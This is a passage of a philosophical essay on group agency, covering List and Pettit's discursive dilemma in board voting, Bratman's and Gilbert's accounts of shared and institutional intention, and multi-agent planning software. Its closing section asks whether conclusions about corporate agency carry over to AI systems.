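The problem can arise even without a rule that everyone accepts in advance. Pauer-Studer recounts List and Pettit's example of three climate experts who vote on whether emissions are above a threshold, whether emissions above it would cause a certain rise in temperature, and whether that rise will happen. One expert accepts all three claims, another accepts only the first, and the last accepts only the second. There is therefore a majority for each of the first two claims, but a majority against the third, which follows from them.

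An ordinary board can face this dilemma. Each director can hold any of four combinations of views on demand and the plant, so three directors have 64 possible combinations between them, and the dilemma arises in six. If all 64 were equally likely, the board would face it about 9% of the time. For a very large board with an odd number of members, the figure would approach 25%. These figures are only an illustration, because real directors read the same reports and influence one another.

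### The impossibility theorem

A board might hope to escape by using something other than simple majority voting. List and Pettit proved that no method of combining the members' judgements can meet four conditions, each of which seems reasonable by itself:

1. **Universal domain.** The method works for every combination of views the members might hold, provided each member's own views are consistent and complete.
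2. **Collective rationality.** The group's judgements are consistent and complete, so it accepts either each proposition under consideration or the opposite.
3. **Anonymity.** All members' views count equally.
4. **Systematicity.** The group's judgement on a proposition depends only on what the members think about that proposition, and it depends on this in the same way for every proposition.

The theorem applies to groups of two or more people who judge connected propositions like the board's. It resembles Kenneth Arrow's earlier theorem about combining people's rankings of options into one ranking.

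The proof for the three directors starts from anonymity and systematicity, which together imply that only the number of votes matters and that the same number has the same effect for every proposition. In the table, two directors accept that demand is sufficient, two accept that the plant can supply it, and two accept that the company should *not* launch. If two votes are enough for the group to accept a proposition, the board accepts both requirements for a launch and also accepts that it should not launch, which is inconsistent. If two votes are not enough, the board must accept the opposite of all three propositions, since it has to take a view on everything. It then accepts that demand is insufficient, that the plant cannot supply it and that the company should launch, which is also inconsistent.

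Majority voting on a board with an odd number of members treats all members equally and all propositions alike, and it accepts any combination of views. It must therefore sometimes produce inconsistent judgements, so a group that wants to remain consistent in all circumstances can't adopt the majority view on every question.

### Ways to restore consistency

The board has to give up one of the conditions. It could give up universal domain by appointing only directors who think alike, but it can't count on them to keep thinking alike. If it accepted only unanimous judgements, it would give up completeness and, here, have no view on demand, the plant or the launch. If it let Ana decide everything, its judgements would be as consistent as hers, but they would just be her judgements.

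List and Pettit think the most promising solution is to relax systematicity, so that the group's judgement on one proposition can depend on what members think about others. In a premise-based procedure, the directors vote only on demand and the plant, and the board derives its decision on the launch from the results. The company launches, although two of its three directors think it should not. In a conclusion-based procedure, the directors vote only on the launch. The company does not launch, and it has no view of its own on demand or the plant that could explain the decision.

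The board could also divide the work. Directors who know the market would judge demand, engineers would judge the plant, and the board would again derive the conclusion. This gives up anonymity as well, because the engineers' views on demand no longer count, but it makes better use of what each person knows.

A company rarely settles connected questions on the same day, so its earlier judgements may have to constrain later ones. Suppose the board votes in January that demand for a product is sufficient, and in February not to launch it. By March, the company must hold that the plant cannot supply the product, even though two directors think it can. If the directors had voted on the plant before voting on the launch, the company would have had to launch. The result can therefore depend on the order of the agenda, which gives some power to whoever sets it.

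In a feedback procedure, the directors take a provisional vote on each question, and the chair tells them if the results conflict. They then discuss which result to change instead of following such an order mechanically. They might decide that the doubts about the plant are more serious and adopt the judgement that it cannot supply the product. Ana and Chloe may still privately think that it can, but they must act on the board's judgement when they speak for the company. This procedure takes longer than deriving the answer by rule, and a persuasive director can steer it, but it lets the group consider which judgement it has least reason to keep.

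Under a premise-based procedure, a group can adopt a conclusion that every member rejects. Suppose a launch also requires the regulator's approval. Ana now doubts only that there is enough demand, Ben doubts only the plant, and Chloe doubts only that the regulator will approve. All three requirements pass by 2 to 1, so the company launches. But each director thinks one requirement is unmet, so each would vote against the launch.

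### How the group depends on its members

List and Pettit say that a group agent's attitudes and actions "supervene" on its members' contributions, which means that the group's attitudes cannot differ unless something in those contributions differs. So they do not think the company has a life of its own apart from the people in it.

However, to know the company's judgement on one question, one needs to know what the directors think about the other questions and which procedure they use. On another board with the same rule, one director accepts both requirements and the other two reject both. One director favours a launch and two oppose it, as on Ana's board. But under the premise-based procedure, this company decides not to launch, because a majority rejects each requirement, while Ana's company decides to launch.

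The same judgement can also come from many different combinations of views. Of the 64 combinations in the original case, 16 lead a premise-based board to launch. If Ben and Chloe swapped opinions, the company would do the same thing. Knowing that the board judged both requirements to be met may therefore explain the launch better than knowing exactly who thought what. List's test for which level of description contains the cause seems to favour the board's judgement.

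### Behaviour or inner workings?

Even philosophers who accept that companies have beliefs disagree about what makes this true. Deborah Tollefsen, in *Groups as Agents* (2015), applies interpretationism to groups and judges whether they have beliefs by how they behave. List and Pettit also use Dennett's intentional stance in *Group Agency*, although they explain beliefs and desires by what those states do, which sounds functionalist. Bryce Huebner, in *Macrocognition* (2014), defends a functionalist view on which states inside the group must function as beliefs and desires. He sets a demanding standard but thinks some groups meet it.

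Interpretationism may imply that too many things are agents. Someone could predict some of humanity's behaviour by ascribing to it the intention to warm the planet, but humanity isn't an agent with that aim. List and Pettit can exclude this case because they require agents to meet standards of rationality, and people also close coal plants and sign climate agreements, which makes no sense if humanity is trying to raise the temperature. Tollefsen adds that an agent must produce speech or writing that others can interpret as its own, and nobody speaks for humanity as a whole.

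David Strohmaier argued in 2020 that interpretationism also has trouble with ordinary committees. He imagines a philosophy department that fills its committees by drawing names from an urn. By chance, the teaching committee and the public engagement committee end up with the same five members, though they remain separate committees with different duties. The teaching committee then decides to hide alarm clocks around the department as a prank. An outside observer who sees the five people hiding clocks cannot tell from their behaviour which committee intended the prank.

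An interpretationist can reply that the observer could ask the committees, since each is disposed to answer and a group's dispositions count as well as its actions. Strohmaier then changes the case so that nobody can ask. Each committee can dissolve itself or the other just by forming the intention to do so. At a joint meeting, the members toss a coin. If it lands heads, each committee intends to dissolve itself; if it lands tails, each intends to dissolve the other. Either way, both committees immediately cease to exist. The members know which intentions the committees formed, but those intentions had no effect on the outside world that would reveal them, and neither committee still exists to answer questions.

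This argument depends on treating the members' discussion as internal to the group, like activity in a brain. Strohmaier says that interpretationists must accept this, since a view that also considered the group's deliberations would hardly differ from functionalism. Perhaps they can reject it, because anyone in the room could hear and interpret what the members say, whereas nobody can listen to neurons in the same way. Interpretationists could also accept that there is no fact about which committee had which intention, though this would seem strange to the members, who had just seen the result of the coin toss. Strohmaier's own solution is that an intention might belong to a committee through a link to that committee's representation of itself, but he only suggests this and does not work out the details.

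The case is strange enough that the two views will usually agree about a real company. But it shows how much an observer can miss by looking only at a group's dealings with outsiders. For example, the minutes of a board meeting may show that a company has made a decision it has not yet acted on.

### Are group agents fictions?

A sceptic can accept all the voting results and still deny that the company believes anything. Pettit (2014), in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, distinguishes three versions of this view and rejects them all. In the "expressive" version, calling a company an agent is only a metaphor, like calling the sea angry. In the "pragmatic" version, the agency belongs in the first place to some person or set of people, and we credit it to the company for convenience. In the "theoretical" version, an account of the social world does not need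 group agents.

The pragmatic version fits a firm whose owner makes every decision, because the firm's judgements are then hers. It is a poor fit for the board with three requirements, because the company judged that it should launch and that judgement could not belong to any director. Appointing a spokesperson would not be enough to help, because someone has to work out what the spokesperson should say, and majority votes may produce a set of statements that no sensible person could defend. In his 2023 article, Pettit lists constructing a group's voice and authorising one as separate requirements.

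The voting results also count, though less decisively, against treating an organisation's beliefs and goals as mere metaphor. If a company has judged that demand is sufficient and has held back only because its plant is too small, one can reasonably expect it to launch once the plant is larger. Calling the sea angry doesn't help anyone predict what it will do if the harbour moves. The company may also have told its bank about the demand, and the bank can hold it to that statement.

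The theoretical version is harder to answer. In *Groups as fictional agents*, Moen (2023) renews the objection to List and Pettit that group agents are fictions. List and Pettit appeal to groups whose attitudes seem impossible to explain through individuals alone. An individualist can reply that anyone who knew the voting procedure and each director's views on demand and the plant could predict the launch without ascribing any beliefs to the company.

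Directors may also vote strategically. Ben believes that demand is sufficient, but he can see that the premise-based procedure will lead to a launch he opposes. If he votes "no" on demand, that requirement fails by 2 to 1 and the launch fails with it. The company is then on record as judging demand insufficient, although two of its three directors believe it is sufficient. Ben's tactics explain how this judgement arose, and a critic can say that they, rather than the company's supposed belief, explain the outcome. But if the sales staff then stop looking for customers because the board found demand insufficient, the recorded judgement helps to explain what they do, even though Ben privately disagrees with it.

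Spiegel goes further, accepting the mathematics of combining judgements but denying that the result belongs to a new entity. On her view, individuals combine their intentions by some rule, such as majority voting, and this produces a synchronised pattern in their behaviour. Talk of "Russia" as an aggressor, for example, should be about individuals who coordinate in waging a war. Adding a collective agent would needlessly add to the things we believe exist.

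The theorem can't settle this dispute, because it concerns which sets of judgements are possible, not who or what holds them. In *Group agency and social ontology*, List claims both that good social science often has to ascribe attitudes to groups and that group agency has individualistic foundations. On that view, the individuals explain how the company comes to have its judgements, and the judgements explain what it does. Spiegel could accept nearly all of those explanations and still refuse to call the company an agent. Someone trying to predict what the company will do would lose little by leaving that disagreement open, as long as they didn't mistake the directors' views on the launch for the company's.

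### Who chooses the procedure?

Pauer-Studer accepts that group agents exist but thinks List and Pettit have not explained what makes a group an agent. Their three conditions for agency describe a mechanism that turns beliefs and desires into action. She argues that a mechanism can only work well or badly, whereas an agent also asks whether it has good reason to pursue its ends. List and Pettit later credit groups with reasoning and critical reflection, but in her view they add these abilities to the mechanical account without explaining how the two fit together.

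The choice of procedure illustrates her objection. The cylinder robot doesn't choose its program, but a court needs a reason to vote on the premises instead of the verdict. If only an agent can choose a procedure for good reasons, the procedure can't be what makes the group an agent. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, finds a similar "bootstrapping puzzle" in Pettit's theory. A set of people is supposed to become a group agent by undertaking to reason as a group, but it seems that only an agent could do this.

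Pauer-Studer's alternative draws on Christine Korsgaard and David Velleman, who think that something must meet certain standards to count as an agent, just as it must have some walls and a roof to count as a house. She rejects Korsgaard's attempt to derive morality from these standards, because people who act immorally are still agents. She adopts Velleman's idea that an agent tries to act in ways that make sense to it. What makes sense for a group depends on the kind of organisation it is, as laid down in its constitution. A charity and a cartel might use the same voting rule, but each has to consider whether its decisions fit its own purposes and legal duties.

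Pauer-Studer's remarks on founding suggest what seems to be a simple answer to the puzzle about origins. The people who establish a company or university and give it a structure are already agents, so they can choose its first procedure for their own reasons. The group can later use that procedure to revise its rules. Her point about purpose is stronger. The theorem shows which combinations of conditions are impossible, but it does not determine whether a court should care more about explaining its verdict or about reaching the one most judges support.

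It is less clear that something must meet these standards to have beliefs and goals. Pauer-Studer denies that the cylinder robot literally has beliefs or desires, because on her view a full agent must be able to assess its ends. But a company that never questions its aim of selling more shoes could still track its sales, notice that a factory has closed and move production elsewhere, which is enough to meet List and Pettit's conditions. If "agent" means something that can justify its ends to itself and to others, such a company is not an agent, and a person who never reflects on what she wants might not be one either.

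### What an agent can do without

A company has no brain. Different people may do the reasoning behind its decisions on different days, and nobody has to consider all of it. A marketing director can judge demand and an engineer can judge the plant without either knowing about the other's subject. The company doesn't seem to need feelings either. In "What is it like to be a group agent?" (2018), List tentatively argues that group agents lack conscious experience.

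If such a company still has beliefs and goals, then an agent doesn't need a brain, a single stream of thought or feelings of its own. But the company's members have all three, so someone could accept that companies are agents and still insist that an agent must have conscious people among its parts. The cylinder robot has no such parts, but only people who already accept List and Pettit's conditions will count it as an agent.

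The board's votes also show that intelligent parts are not enough to make a coherent agent. Ana, Ben and Chloe each reason well and consistently, but majority voting still gives their company judgements it cannot coherently act on. They need a procedure that makes the company's judgements consistent too.

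## Can an organisation have intentions and plans?

List and Pettit's conditions for group agency leave out intentions. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe's board judges in December that the company should launch a product in September. The company may then have a belief about demand and a goal of earning money, but something still has to keep it working on the launch for nine months while the directors deal with other business.

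Roelofs, in *Joint Mental States and Quasi-Agential Groups*, sets out the definitions he thinks List and Pettit mainly rely on. They define an intention as a state that disposes an agent to do something, and that the agent tends to enter when it wants a result and believes the action will bring it about. This makes intention little more than the last step between a desire and an action. The cylinder robot might satisfy the definition every time it rolls towards a cylinder. A company that plans also needs a state that makes it look for ways to achieve what it intends and reject conflicting options. That state might consist of the members' intentions, or of what the company's rules and records settle. Bratman has developed both ideas, the first for small groups and the second for institutions.

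### A trip to Boston

Two strangers on a crowded pavement adjust their steps to avoid colliding, but they are not walking together. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, asks what would have to be added, and answers with the example of two people who share an intention to travel to Boston. Call them Ines and Omar. They share the intention if they meet five conditions:

1. Each intends that the two of them travel to Boston together. "Together" has a weak sense here, in which two strangers on the same plane also travel together, so the definition doesn't presuppose what it is meant to explain.
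2. Each intends that they get there partly because of the other's intention. Ines doesn't meet this condition if she plans to throw Omar into the boot of her car.
3. Each intends that their more detailed plans mesh, and that they respond to each other along the way. The plans can differ, but it must be possible to carry out both.
4. Each will keep the intention if the other does, and only if the other does, other things equal. Perhaps neither would enjoy going alone, or each needs the other's help to board the plane.
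5. All this is common knowledge, in the sense that it is out in the open and each can find out about it.

The third condition deals with a case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, in which two people intend to paint a house together, but one plans to paint it all green and the other all purple. Unless they also intend to reconcile their plans, they do not share an intention to paint the house.

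David Velleman raised a difficulty for the first condition. Intending something means settling that it will happen, so if Ines intends that they both go, Omar seems to have no say. Bratman answers with the fourth condition. Ines can be fairly confident that Omar will keep his intention if she keeps hers, so she can intend the whole trip while he remains free to withdraw. People often intend things that depend on matters outside their control, such as sunbathing this afternoon when the forecast is good. Ines can likewise rely on a prediction about Omar and still cooperate with him, because she can predict what he will do without thinking that he has no choice.

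Once these conditions hold, the ordinary norms on each person's plans produce teamwork. Ines intends that they both reach Boston, so if Omar can't manage his luggage, means-end coherence puts pressure on her to help him. Consistency puts pressure on her not to take the only car to the airport before he is ready. They can have different reasons for going. She may want to see her sister, and he may have a conference.

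Bratman claims only that these conditions are sufficient, and he allows that other psychological mechanisms could play the same role. He also allows much of the content to be implicit. Ines never has to think about meshing plans, as long as she tends to adjust hers when they clash with Omar's.

The trip doesn't require a new agent, because every intention in it belongs to Ines or to Omar. They have no procedure that could give the pair a judgement of its own, and if both changed their minds, no intention to go would remain. Belonging to a larger agent is also different from sharing an intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a graduate student whose research the United States funds to win the space race. He is part of the country, but he cares only about his career and his mortgage. Ines and Omar, by contrast, are each committed to their trip.

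### Gilbert's joint commitment

Margaret Gilbert, Bratman's main rival on this subject, bases shared intention on joint commitment. People enter a joint commitment when each openly expresses readiness to be committed together with the others, and they can cancel it only if all of them agree. In her best-known example, Jack and Sue are walking together and Jack goes so fast that Sue can't keep up. Sue is entitled to rebuke him, and Gilbert infers that he owes it to her to walk at a suitable pace.

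Bratman agrees that people who act together usually have such obligations, often because they have made promises. But he denies that sharing an intention requires them. One person may have coerced or deceived the other, or the two may be torturing someone, which nobody can be obliged to continue. He also imagines a string quartet of Ayn Rand readers who insist they owe one another nothing but could still play well by responding to one another's playing. Gilbert replies that the obligations she means are not moral and exist even when one partner has coerced the other. This protects her claim from his examples but makes the obligations harder to explain, since she treats joint commitment as a basic notion.

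Gilbert's and Bratman's theories differ most clearly over whether each participant has to intend the joint action. Roelofs recounts Gilbert's example of two people who set out for a certain point and then both privately lose their resolve. Gilbert thinks that until one of them speaks up, they still jointly intend to get there, although neither intends it individually. On Bratman's account, they no longer have a shared intention. Roelofs sides with Bratman because only their binding commitment to each other seems to survive.

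Bratman's view seems to explain the climbers' motives better. If they keep climbing, it is because each expects the other to object to stopping, or feels bound by what they agreed. But a public agreement can evidently keep people doing what they agreed to do after they have privately lost enthusiasm for it, and organisations rely on this.

### Teams of programs

Computer scientists who wanted programs to work in teams faced the same questions in a practical form, because they had to specify what each program stores and when it may change it. Barbara Grosz and Candace Sidner introduced one answer, called SharedPlans, at a workshop in 1986, and Grosz and Sarit Kraus generalised it in the 1990s. According to Grosz and Hunsberger, in *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity*, the members of a group have a SharedPlan for a task when:

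- each intends that the group do the task;
- they mutually believe in at least part of a recipe for it;
- they have individual or group plans for the steps in the recipe;
- they intend that whoever has taken on a step succeed in it;
- they are committed to deciding together whatever the plan leaves open.

The theory distinguishes intending *to* do something from intending *that* something be the case. If a band agrees that Bob will drive the van to a concert, Bob intends to drive it, and the others intend that he be able to drive it. Their intention gives them a reason not to borrow the van that afternoon.

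The original theory did not fully explain how members keep their intentions aligned as they fill in the details. Suppose two friends intend that they make dinner together tonight. One then intends that they make it at Martha's house, and the other that they make it at Larry's. Each has filled in the plan sensibly, but they no longer have the same plan. Grosz and Hunsberger therefore add the rule that members may change their intentions about the group's activity only in line with a group decision. The rule applies to subgroups as well as individuals.

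Programs need an exact procedure for reaching group decisions, such as unanimous consent or an auction. The procedure has to specify what each member can contribute and when, which combinations of contributions count as a decision, and how everyone learns the result. Grosz and Hunsberger treat the decision as a social fact, not as a mental act of the group. The decision obliges the members to update their intentions, and each member does so internally.

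They extend IRMA to handle this. Their design keeps the filters and the means-end reasoner and adds a store of group decisions and obligations, a component that manages the decision procedures, and another that updates the agent's intentions. When a musician's program receives an invitation to play on Friday night, the compatibility filter will normally discard the invitation if the musician already has a concert across the country that night. Otherwise, the program can propose the new concert to the rest of the band.

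Grosz and Hunsberger argue that their model reconciles Bratman's and Gilbert's accounts. They use only ordinary individual intentions, as Bratman does, and adopt Gilbert's rule that members may not change the plan unilaterally. They don't try to accommodate Gilbert's most controversial claim, that a group can share an intention that no member is personally disposed to carry out, because they don't regard that as collective intention.

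Hector Levesque, Philip Cohen and José Nunes developed a second approach, joint intentions, in their 1990 paper "On Acting Together". It extends Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals, which an agent may drop once it believes them achieved or impossible. This rule causes problems in a team. Suppose two delivery robots are moving a cabinet to the fourth floor and the one in front discovers that every lift is broken. If it dropped the goal without telling the other robot, the other would keep holding its end of the cabinet.

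In the team version, if a member privately comes to believe that the shared goal has been reached, is impossible or no longer matters, it must adopt the new goal of making that belief mutual. The front robot must therefore tell its partner about the lifts before it is free of the commitment. This duty to inform teammates is part of the definition of joint commitment, so a programmer who implements the definition doesn't have to foresee every reason for stopping, such as broken lifts or cancelled orders.

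Nick Jennings built on joint intentions in a system called GRATE*, and Milind Tambe combined them with SharedPlans in a system called STEAM. GRATE* requires a team to commit to a complete recipe with every task assigned, so it does not allow the partial plans that Bratman thought essential. STEAM calculates whether a message is worth sending, because a team that reported everything would spend much of its time communicating. Tambe found that agents without explicit team goals and commitments often had to rely on coordination rules written for one setting, and that their teamwork failed as a result.

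### From shared intentions to institutional ones

A company can't plan only through an intention that all its members share, as Brown (2025) explains in *Bratman on institutional agency*. An institution's intention can survive when its members are replaced. Some members don't care about the intention or have never heard of it, and many never deal with one another, so they can't have the interlocking intentions that Ines and Omar have.

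In his 2022 book *Shared and Institutional Agency*, Bratman therefore explains an institution's intentions through its rules of procedure. He adapts the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's account of social rules. A social procedural rule exists when people regularly follow a procedure to settle certain questions and endorse it as a standard. Bratman explains the endorsement with a modified version of shared intention. The institution intends an action if the rule's output favours it, and accepts a proposition on the same basis. Acceptance amounts to belief only if it is closely tied to evidence, which it often isn't. For example, an oil company may accept a claim about the climate partly because it is good for profits.

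The premise-based board fits this account. Only one of the three directors favours the launch, so they need not share an intention to launch. But they endorse the rule, which yields a decision to launch, so the company intends to launch.

On Bratman's account, an organisation can have intentions without most of the other attitudes that accompany them in a person. Davidson held that attributing one attitude makes sense only against a dense web of others. Bratman denies that this holds for institutions. He describes a company that intends to send medical supplies to a certain country. Some of its staff want to relieve suffering, some want to keep promises to donors, and others are thinking of legal requirements. The company need not take a view on which of these is its reason. Roth (2023), reviewing Bratman's book, calls this a form of intention decoupled from reasons.

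Peter French had given decision procedures a similar importance in his 1979 article "The Corporation as a Moral Person". He argued that a corporation has an internal decision structure, made up of a chart of positions and responsibilities and a set of rules for recognising a decision as the corporation's own. These rules include its basic policies. When executives vote through the proper channels and in line with policy, their votes also count as the corporation's decision, whereas a manager who takes a bribe acts only for himself.

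French and Bratman agree that a decision can belong to a company because of how people reached it. But French modelled corporate action on Davidson's theory, so he needed to show that the company acts for corporate reasons, which its policies help to supply. Bratman can ascribe an intention even when the company has not settled on a reason. His account also gives more weight to the company's later decisions, which an intention in his sense has to shape.

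### A budget at work

Suppose the board's procedure produces a budget of £5 million for next year, including £1.2 million to launch the product in September and a reserve of £300,000. The budget is an intention in Bratman's sense if it plays the three roles an intention plays in a person.

The budget first has to prompt people to look for ways to carry it out. It is a partial plan because it doesn't name a supplier or a packaging design. The operations manager has to settle both in time, and if she has ordered nothing by March, the finance director will ask why.

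It also has to filter options. In April a sales manager proposes a £400,000 stand at a trade fair. The stand would cost more than the reserve, so the finance director turns it down without asking whether the fair would do more for the company than the launch. A £200,000 stand would fit within the reserve, so the directors could consider it on its merits. The company may also have a filter override, such as a rule that the board reopens the budget if revenue falls 10% below forecast.

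Finally, the budget has to control what the company does when the time comes. In July the supplier's invoice arrives, and a clerk pays it because it falls within the amount budgeted for the launch. By then Chloe has retired. The clerk doesn't know what the company is launching, and Ben still thinks the launch is a mistake.

The distinction between intended results and side effects also applies to organisations. Suppose a company's directors expect a new product to take customers from an older one, but nobody has the job of driving those customers away. If the older product kept selling, the company would have no reason to change its plan.

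An approved budget works as a company's plan only if it constrains what managers later spend. If managers spent money on whatever seemed best each week, and the board always approved the overspending afterwards, the budget would be only a forecast. Even a working budget has effects only through employees who intend to follow it, but their intentions can be much narrower than the company's. A clerk who intends to pay approved invoices need not intend the company's September launch. To predict that the company will turn down a trade fair in April and launch in September, someone has to know what the budget contains and that people follow it.

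### What is the company's reason?

Brown argues that individuals and procedural rules, which Bratman builds his account from, are not enough to explain an institution's evidence or reasons. An institution's evidence can't just be whatever it feeds into its procedures, because an oil company might exclude well-supported findings about the climate and admit fringe views instead. It also can't be everything any member has evidence for, because one member may have good evidence for a claim and another good evidence against it.

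Reasons raise a similar problem. Bratman suggests that a procedure's output can include a purpose, such as relieving suffering by sending the supplies, and that the company's later activity will then respond to that purpose. Brown imagines an oil company whose procedure produces a decision to reduce activity in a river delta to protect birds, although the company's real aim is to attract green investors. It may even make sure that the birds benefit, because the investors check. The official purpose then guides the work, but it isn't why the company acts. Conversely, a company with a long record of giving up profit for the environment may adopt a green policy for the environment's sake without recording any purpose.

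Brown's main concern is how to praise, blame and otherwise assess institutions. A missing reason matters less to whether an organisation can have a plan, since the medical company can book aircraft without deciding why it is sending the supplies. It matters more when circumstances change. If the receiving country no longer needs help, staff who wanted to relieve suffering will think the plan has lost its point, while staff who wanted to keep the promise to donors may not. The company then has to decide on its reason before it can know whether to reconsider the plan.

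### Acting without a mind

Everything so far assumes that some state of an organisation could count as an intention, and many philosophers reject this because they reject functionalism. Silver, in *Group Action Without Group Minds* (2022), argues that a group can act for reasons even if they are right. He starts from the causal theory of action, on which behaviour is an action if mental events that constitute or convey the agent's reasons cause it in the right way. Silver replaces "mental" with "internal". He argues that responding to reasons is what is essential to action. People need mental states to do this, but a group's members can do it on the group's behalf.

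His example is Amazon's purchase of the grocery chain Whole Foods. Suppose management had a strategy of entering the grocery business, analysts looked for companies that fitted it, directors assessed the proposal, and other employees carried it out. They may all have worked for their salaries, but what they did at work depended on the strategy. If the analysts had found the purchase worthwhile only below a certain price, and the seller had insisted on more, Amazon would not have bought the company. Its behaviour was therefore sensitive to a reason for buying.

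One objection is that the employees' mental states still fully explain what the organisation does. Silver answers that these need not be the group's mental states. He also imagines management software that takes in a firm's market position, works out the best strategy and issues instructions. Employees would have to understand the instructions, but the software would connect the firm's reasons to its behaviour.

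Silver still relies on a kind of functionalism, but about responding to reasons rather than about minds. The best-known objection to functionalism about minds is Ned Block's thought experiment in which the people of China organise themselves to copy the activity of a brain. It seems absurd that the nation would feel pain, but much less absurd that a well-organised nation could respond to reasons, because responding to reasons doesn't have to feel like anything. Silver argues that we can say groups act while leaving open whether they have minds.

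Silver extends the argument to intentional action. He suggests that an action is intentional because there is a standard by which it succeeds or fails, and that a group's reasons can set that standard. This may explain why Amazon's purchase was intentional, but a plan exists before anyone acts on it. In January, the company with the new budget has done nothing about its September launch. A competitor may have equally good reasons to launch a similar product without having decided anything. The first company differs because it has adopted a budget that will be a reason against the trade fair in April. Silver could call the budget an organisational state and deny that it is a mental one, but the finance director would still turn down the trade fair.

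## How far do conclusions about organisations carry over to AI systems?

A company can keep to a budget for a year although no single brain contains the plan. An AI system has no human mind either, so it is natural to ask the same questions about both. Christian List's 2021 paper "Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence" addresses these questions, ten years after his book with Philip Pettit.

### Two kinds of non-human agent

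List's argument starts from his and Pettit's definition of an agent, which mentions neither people nor machines. Fourie (2026) reports in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* that List thinks firms, courts and states literally meet this definition, because social scientists could not otherwise make sense of their behaviour.

List argues that some AI systems meet the same definition, with electronic parts in place of human members. Organisations and AI systems can also both do things that would count as intentional if a human did them, but that nobody can trace to a particular person's decision. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published comment on List's paper, illustrates this with the United States, whose dealings with Russia are not solely the work of its leaders, and with a medical tool that keeps learning from new data and makes diagnoses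 its developers could not have predicted. List concludes that the questions people ask about organisations, such as whether they can bear responsibility or have rights, also arise for AI systems, and that the same tests can help answer them.

When an organisation and an AI system meet the same definition of agency, only conclusions that follow from that definition carry over from one to the other. A company and a delivery robot may both be agents, but the fact that the company can sign contracts doesn't show that the robot can. Each system also has to meet the definition itself, and a medical tool that only sorts scans into healthy and diseased is a doubtful case, because it may have no goal that it could pursue in more than one way. Being unpredictable isn't enough to make it an agent, since the weather is unpredictable too.

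Laukyte (2017), in *Artificial agents among us*, had already drawn a stronger conclusion. She argues that if artificial agents meet the conditions on which we grant rights to group agents, it would be inconsistent to refuse them similar rights. An agent must meet List and Pettit's standards of rationality and be interactive, meaning that its actions affect other agents. She argues that such an agent can bear responsibility and count as a person. She takes both ideas from List and Pettit, for whom a person is anything that can take part in a system of mutual obligations, such as contract law, whether or not it resembles a human being.

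List and Pettit set three requirements for responsibility, and Laukyte applies them to a military robot that comes across a child soldier preparing to shoot at civilians. One is that the robot faces a morally significant choice, which it plainly does. Another is that it can judge that choice. A group can make moral judgements through its members, and Laukyte admits that a robot has no members. She replies that robots might learn to act rightly by observing people, and that nothing in principle stops a future machine from understanding why the behaviour is right.

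The robot must also control what it does. Laukyte argues that its designers do not deprive it of control, just as our neurons do not deprive us of it. But neurons are parts of a person, while the designers are outside the robot, more like the founders who wrote a company's constitution. Her conclusion may still hold, since founders do not control everything their company later does.

### What the comparison adds

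Anyone who accepts that companies are agents must also accept that an agent doesn't need a brain or feelings of its own. The remaining conditions for agency are ones that an engineer can look for in a machine.

Companies also give List a reason to treat agency and consciousness separately. In his 2025 article, he prefers "thin" definitions, which build in few assumptions, so that a finding about one capacity does not accidentally settle whether a system has another. He thinks free will requires intentional agency, a choice between alternatives and causal control over the result, and that companies and some AI systems could have all three without experiencing anything. If companies are agents and are not conscious, they are a real example of agency without experience, which philosophers usually illustrate with an imaginary "zombie" that behaves like a person but feels nothing.

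The study of groups also shows that members who are each consistent can reach inconsistent judgements together, as three directors did when they voted on a launch. The same can happen in software. Suppose a shop has three language models vote on refund claims, and its policy is to pay if and only if the item is faulty and the customer returned it in time. One model votes that both conditions are met, another that only the first is, and the third that only the second is, so only one model votes to pay. The majority vote is against a refund, but the majority votes on the two conditions would give the customer reasons to claim one.

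More accurate models would disagree less often, but as long as they can disagree, the problem can return. Three identical models with the same input and no randomness would always agree, but voting would then be pointless. The shop could instead have the models vote only on the fault and the date, and derive the decision from the results. The comparison is less direct for a single model, which has no votes to combine. It may still give conflicting answers to differently worded questions, and its designers would need another way to make those answers consistent.

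### Borrowed understanding

The strongest objection to the comparison is that a company may have beliefs only because human minds give its words meaning. The directors, the sales staff and the bank all understand the board's record that demand is sufficient. Without people who understood it, the record would be marks on paper. If a company's beliefs do depend on human minds in this way, they are no precedent for beliefs in a machine.

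The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez has raised a version of this objection against companies themselves. As Fourie explains, Velasquez thinks that individual people have "intrinsic" intentionality because each has a conscious mind that literally contains beliefs and purposes. He thinks groups have only "as-if" intentionality, meaning that we describe them by analogy with people, or a legal system decides to treat them as though they had minds.

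A related worry is that groups have members and machines generally do not. Laukyte replies that a group agent is a single entity whose agency is more than the sum of its members' agency. That may be true, but the group could still need members who understand what they are doing. Laukyte also relies on an "as if" version of Dennett's intentional stance, which lets us judge a machine's conduct to be rational without attributing mental states to it. Velasquez already accepts this for companies, and he could accept it for robots without changing his view of either.

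A functionalist can answer him more directly. A company may judge that it should launch a product although every director thinks it should not, as the board with three requirements did. The company cannot have got that judgement from any director. The directors supply the meaning of the words in the judgement, but a functionalist explains this meaning by how the company uses its records. The company's record is about demand because sales reports can change it and because it guides how much the staff order. The delivery robot's record of the lift could have meaning for the same reason. It changes when the lift breaks down and then makes the robot take the ramp, even if no engineer ever reads it.

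Suppose a company replaces its directors and staff one at a time with software that responds to reports and instructions exactly as they did, so its orders and contracts stay the same. A functionalist will say that the company still believes demand is sufficient after the last person has left. Velasquez will say that it only seems to believe this. He doesn't have to point to a difference in its behaviour, since a perfect forgery buys as much as a real banknote while it goes undetected, and is still a forgery because of where it came from.

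The functionalist reply explains how a machine's states could have meaning without human members, but it assumes functionalism. Companies can't provide independent evidence for that assumption, because the ones we know have people in them. So anyone who thinks understanding must come from a conscious mind somewhere can accept everything List says about companies and still deny that it carries over to AI.

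The reply also leaves open what a machine's states mean. The robot's record might represent that the lift is working, that its doors open when called or that this is a quick route to the fourth floor. On most days, if one of these is true, so are the others. Someone unsure what the board's minutes meant could ask the directors, but the robot's engineers would have to find a case where only some of these are true, such as a lift that works but is very slow, and see what the robot does.

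Language models complicate the objection because they learn from text that people wrote and understood, so a model's words may have meaning for the same reason that a company's do. But most of those writers have no part in running the model and cannot correct it when it uses their words in a new way, whereas a company director can object that the minutes are wrong.

### Companies that include AI systems

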